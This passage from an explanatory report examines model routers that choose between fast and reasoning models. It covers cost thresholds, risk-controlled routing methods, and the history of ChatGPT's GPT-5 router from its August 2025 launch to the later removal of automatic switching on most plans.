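With the same number of attempts, starting at the highest level solved more tasks than laddering, so laddering's advantage is its lower cost. For Sol, two attempts at Extra High solve 3.1 percentage points more tasks than laddering and cost $2.25 more per task, which is worth the extra money if an unsolved task would cost the user more than about $73. For Luna, that threshold is about 87 cents.

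Laddering doesn't always save money either. On Terminal-Bench, it cost more than using the highest level alone for four of the eight models. It cost 88.3% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often failed its first attempt and had to start again. Several of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models such as this one, so the result isn't favorable to the company's products.

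Laddering also depends on a reliable check. Sol solved 68 of 89 terminal tasks at Low, so the second attempts added about ten. If the check had caught only half of the failures, the second attempts would have added about five, and laddering would have solved roughly as many tasks as Extra High alone. Most of the AI reviewers in Barres and colleagues' office tests caught 22% to 38% of failed runs. With a check that weak, laddering would have solved between 70 and 72 tasks, fewer than Extra High. A poor check can also reject right answers, which wastes money on second attempts and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

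Sun and colleagues call laddering a "stopgap", partly because many users have no reliable way to check the answers. On the graduate science questions, for example, the simulation used the answer key to check them.

### Do routers take the stakes into account?

None of these benchmarks gives extra weight to serious errors. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has one of the broadest scoring systems. It measures accuracy, cost, how often a router picks the cheapest model that would answer correctly, whether its choice stays the same when a query is reworded or contains typos, and how much delay it adds. An operator can change how much cost counts relative to accuracy, but a wrong dose and a wrong trivia answer lower the accuracy score equally. Training a router on such scores therefore doesn't teach it to treat the two errors differently.

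Semantic matching might help here, since the subject of a question is a rough guide to its stakes. vLLM's router, for example, lets an operator define categories, so a hospital could create one for medication. But the router would still choose the model with the highest average accuracy in that category, regardless of how much harm each model's errors would do. It would also miss high stakes that the text doesn't reveal, as when a question about a dose is worded as plain arithmetic.

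Some newer methods promise to control risk. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, let a router pick several models instead of one and combine their answers, usually by a vote. The operator sets a limit α on how often the chosen group may contain no model with the right answer. If no model would be right, the router should decline to answer. To set its level of caution, the method uses n questions with known results and picks the smallest groups for which

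(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The average miss rate then stays within the limit on new questions of the same kind. Across seven models and four benchmarks, the method was on average 3.6 points more accurate than the routers it started from.

Under the formula, a limit of 1 in 1,000 also requires at least 999 graded questions, even with no misses. More importantly, every miss counts the same, so if 2% of requests concern medicine and the limit is 5%, the router could miss on every medical request and still meet the limit. The limit also applies to the group of models rather than the final answer, so if only one model is right, it can still be outvoted.

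A method by Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, comes closer to weighing harm. It starts from an existing rule, such as "always use the fast mode", and changes as few decisions as possible to keep

P(loss ≥ c) ≤ ε,

where the operator chooses the loss, the cutoff c and the limit ε. The method switches to another option wherever that most reduces the chance of a loss above the cutoff. This is the error reduction, but it counts only the errors that the operator considers serious. The team tried the method on deciding when a language model should use its thinking mode, among other tasks, and it met or nearly met its limits.

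An operator could assign losses so that a wrong dose exceeds the cutoff and a wrong puzzle answer doesn't. The method would then limit how often serious errors happen, much as Abbas and colleagues' caps do, but it would treat an error just above the cutoff the same as one that kills somebody. Someone would also have to estimate the loss from each error in the examples used to set the threshold, which is hard because a chatbot company seldom learns what its users did with an answer.

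### How models respond to high stakes

A model that recognised high stakes could reason for longer without any router. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, November 2026) seems to suggest that most models instead reason less when the stakes are high. In the study, 21 models acted as a manager assigning projects to either a person or an AI system. Each model was told how accurate the two workers were likely to be and how much the person would enjoy the work. In one version, it was also told whether the project had low, medium or high stakes. Of the ten models that reason before answering and have visible token counts, nine used fewer tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low, and Gemini 4 used more.

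The likely reason is that high stakes made the decision easier, since a manager who has already decided that only accuracy matters just has to compare two numbers. All ten models used more tokens when the person's enjoyment favoured a less accurate worker. When the stakes were high, the models gave accuracy much more weight, and in five of the 21, enjoyment never outweighed it.

The models therefore responded to the stakes by changing their choices rather than by thinking longer. The token counts came from an exploratory analysis, and the instructions for these decisions gave both workers' expected accuracy. A parent's question about a dose is different, because higher stakes don't make the arithmetic simpler. Giving models the same calculation once as homework and once as a dose for a sick child would show whether they work harder when an error could hurt someone.

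## What happened when ChatGPT chose the model for its users

Benchmarks test routers on questions with known answers. In August 2025, OpenAI made a router the default in ChatGPT, where users' questions don't come with known answers. OpenAI has since removed automatic switching to a reasoning model from most ChatGPT plans.

### The menu before GPT-5

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT subscribers could choose among models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. The names were a poor guide, since o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 wasn't, despite its higher number. OpenAI had added GPT-4.1 in May as an alternative to o3 and o4-mini for "simpler, everyday coding needs". So a subscriber with a programming question had to judge how hard it was and remember which model suited that difficulty.

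On August 7, OpenAI replaced all five models with GPT-5, which consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking, and a router that chose between them.

### How the router chose

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) and *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) list the same four things the router took into account: the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it would need, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". Complexity roughly measures difficulty, but nothing on the list directly measures stakes. The parent's question about syrup is short and simple and needs no tools, so it would probably have gone to the fast model unless the router treated health as a special type of conversation.

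OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and "measured correctness". The first two depend on users noticing a problem. If a subscriber found a quick answer too shallow and switched to GPT-5 Thinking, the router could learn from that. But a parent who didn't notice that ChatGPT had given the wrong medicine dose would have had no reason to switch. Measured correctness could catch such errors, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured correctness on real requests.

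### Complaints and a longer menu

Many users were unhappy with the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance and that many people blamed the router. The AI news site The Decoder reported that some users found the switching opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint.

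On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and predicted that most would want Auto. It also brought GPT-4o back for all paying users and gave them a setting that restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Within a week, subscribers had a menu about as long as the old one, with the router as one of the options.

Some users then complained that GPT-5 Thinking was slow. On September 17, OpenAI added a control for thinking time and moved Plus subscribers from the Extended setting to a shorter one, Standard. It recommended the longer settings "when the stakes are higher or the question is more difficult", one of the few times it has told users to consider the stakes. However, ChatGPT kept the last setting a person had picked, so someone who chose Extended for a serious question would go on using it for trivial ones until they changed it back.

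### What Altman's figures show

On August 10, three days after the launch, Sam Altman reported that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. Willison (2025) commented that this showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

Even among Plus subscribers, 93% had not used a reasoning model on a given day. This is strong evidence that people mostly didn't pick reasoning when the choice was theirs, but it doesn't show that they chose badly, because the fast model may work just as well for a recipe or a birthday message.

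The figures are percentages of users, not messages, so the router may have upgraded only a small share of messages. If everyone sent ten messages a day and each message had the same chance of an upgrade, upgrading 0.7% of messages would reach 7% of users, and upgrading 2.7% would reach 24%.

Other things also changed on August 7 besides the router. People who had used o3 could no longer select it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 Thinking did better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer tokens, so it was probably faster to respond. Subscribers could still select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, and many may have tried it out of curiosity in the first few days. Each of these could have raised the figures even without the router.

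Other changes would have lowered Altman's figures. The Decoder reported that OpenAI at first sharply cut the number of reasoning requests paying customers could make, then raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week. OpenAI had also warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, so some of them may not have had it when Altman gave the figures. To isolate the router's effect, OpenAI would have had to give everyone GPT-5 but give only a random group the router.

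Even a precise estimate of that effect wouldn't show whether the router upgraded the right requests, because a router that picked messages at random could have produced the same increase. The commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested did no better than random choice.

OpenAI reported that with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With thinking, they were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. Because one figure compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o and the other with o3, they don't show how many errors a user avoided when the router switched from the fast model to the reasoning model. They do suggest that people who had always used GPT-4o got more accurate answers from the new default, even if the router never sent their requests to the reasoning model.

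### Routing people in distress

On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its router would send some sensitive conversations, such as those where its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI chose reasoning models for these high-stakes conversations because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

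By late September, OpenAI was testing a broader version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Users objected that ChatGPT didn't tell them it had switched models unless they asked, and some found the practice patronising, according to The Decoder. One user's technical analysis found that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about its own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Others reported similar results, but these tests can't show how often this happened across ChatGPT. If the analysis is right, some of these users got a more restrictive model rather than a more capable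 one.

False alarms are hard to avoid when a detector looks for something rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in acute distress, and the detector catches 90% of those messages but also flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about 11 harmless messages for every real case it caught. That may still be worthwhile if a needless switch only makes a reply slower or stiffer and a good answer could help keep someone safe. But most people who noticed a switch wouldn't have needed it.

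On October 3, OpenAI stopped sending these conversations to reasoning models. It had updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and said it now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. Anyone using Auto or a model without reasoning would be switched to GPT-5 Instant instead, which would answer sooner. The stakes for a person in distress hadn't changed, but if OpenAI's claim was right, waiting for a reasoning model no longer made errors less likely.

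OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. This is a large improvement in the default model, but it is limited evidence that the model had caught up with GPT-5 Thinking.

### Why free users lost the router

On December 11, 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users to reasoning on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that this was "to maximize choice", but also that users could "still" select Thinking, so the change removed the automatic option without adding a new one.

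WIRED reported other reasons for the rollback, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more requests to reasoning models cost OpenAI money. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience. It said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

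These explanations can all be true. People who dislike waiting may complain in feedback and also use ChatGPT less, and the fast model is cheaper to run. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not checking which model they had. The article offers no evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but Altman's figures suggest that few people would switch models manually.

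The claim that daily use fell comes from one unnamed source, and The Decoder's summary doesn't give the size of the drop. A drop also wouldn't mean that the router had made answers worse. In Mahmood's model, users give up after a failed answer, but these users reportedly left because of the wait. Users notice a wait even when the answer is right, and they wouldn't notice most of the errors that reasoning prevented, so daily use is a poor measure of whether the upgrades were worthwhile.

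Disliking the wait can still be reasonable. If a user's time is valued at $33.54 an hour, a two-minute wait costs about $1.12. If reasoning prevents two errors in every hundred answers, the wait is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $56. Errors on many casual questions would cost far less. The Decoder criticises the "Answer now" button, which lets people cut the reasoning short, and advises anyone who wants a good answer to avoid it. But pressing it may be the right choice for a question about a film.

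OpenAI stopped sending conversations with users in distress to reasoning models in October, before the December change. An Instant model would therefore have answered a free user in distress who had left ChatGPT on Auto both just before and after December 11. The Decoder and Gizmodo both treated the loss of this routing as part of the December change. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

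### Where automatic switching survived

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026, the company replaced Auto on the main menu with an "Auto-switch to Thinking" setting, which was on by default only for people whose last chat had used Auto.

Subscribers had a reason to leave the setting on. According to OpenAI, in mid-2026 the reasoning that ChatGPT added automatically didn't count towards the limit on reasoning that users selected themselves. A Plus subscriber could therefore save that allowance for requests that needed reasoning but didn't get it automatically. OpenAI removed automatic switching from both plans on September 14, without giving a reason in its release notes.

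The table shows what had happened to automatic switching on each plan by December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's release notes and help pages, including *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | Automatic switching to more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | Ended December 11, 2025 |
| Plus and Pro | Ended September 14, 2026, except for safety |
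| Enterprise and Edu | Ended by November 2026, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |
| Business | Still available, with a setting to control it |

OpenAI's release notes through October 2026 don't mention automatic reasoning returning for Free and Go users, and its December help page lists only the Think button for them. On Business accounts, automatic reasoning can use up a user's reasoning allowance even when the menu shows Instant.

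On most of these plans, OpenAI stopped switching models based on a request's difficulty but kept some switching for safety or medical use. Older models on Enterprise accounts may also still switch for personal finance features. These exceptions all concern subjects where errors can do serious harm. OpenAI doesn't explain in these documents what triggers a switch or whether the new model is stronger, so the exceptions may have more to do with restrictions or special features than with preventing errors.

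In April 2026, OpenAI also introduced "Fast answers", a feature that automatically gives quick replies to common factual questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. It works on every plan, and users can turn it off. Such questions are good candidates for less computation because more reasoning is unlikely to improve a correct answer.

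How much free users lose without a router depends on how often the default model makes errors that a stronger option would avoid. In August 2026, OpenAI compared models on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. The share of responses containing a factual error was about 62% lower for GPT-5.6 Luna, the new free model, than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, the subscribers' model.

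If GPT-5.5 Instant had made errors in 10% of these responses, for example, Luna would have made them in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. The update would then have cut free users' error rate by 6.2 percentage points, and moving to Sol would cut it by only another 0.6 points. At the earlier cost of 61 cents, moving to Sol would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about $102. The comparison is between model tiers, so it doesn't show how much a free user would gain by pressing Think.

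### How to compare users with a router

ChatGPT's history can't show whether users or the router chose better, because people normally saw only one model's answer to each request. Researchers could find out by collecting real requests and asking the people who wrote them which ones they would upgrade. The router would then choose the same number of requests to upgrade, and the researchers would grade both models' answers to every request.

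Suppose, for illustration, that users and the router each choose 200 of the same 1,000 requests to send to the stronger model, and that 120 requests are in both groups. The difference in errors depends on the 80 requests that only the users chose and the 80 that only the router chose. If the stronger model corrects 5 errors in the users' 80 and 10 in the router's 80, the router's choices prevent 5 more errors.

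The users could still have made the better choices. If one of the five errors their upgrades prevented was a wrong dose for a child, and all ten that the router's upgrades prevented were in trivia answers, the users would have prevented more harm. The researchers would therefore have to ask people how serious an error in each answer would be for them, preferably before showing them the answers.
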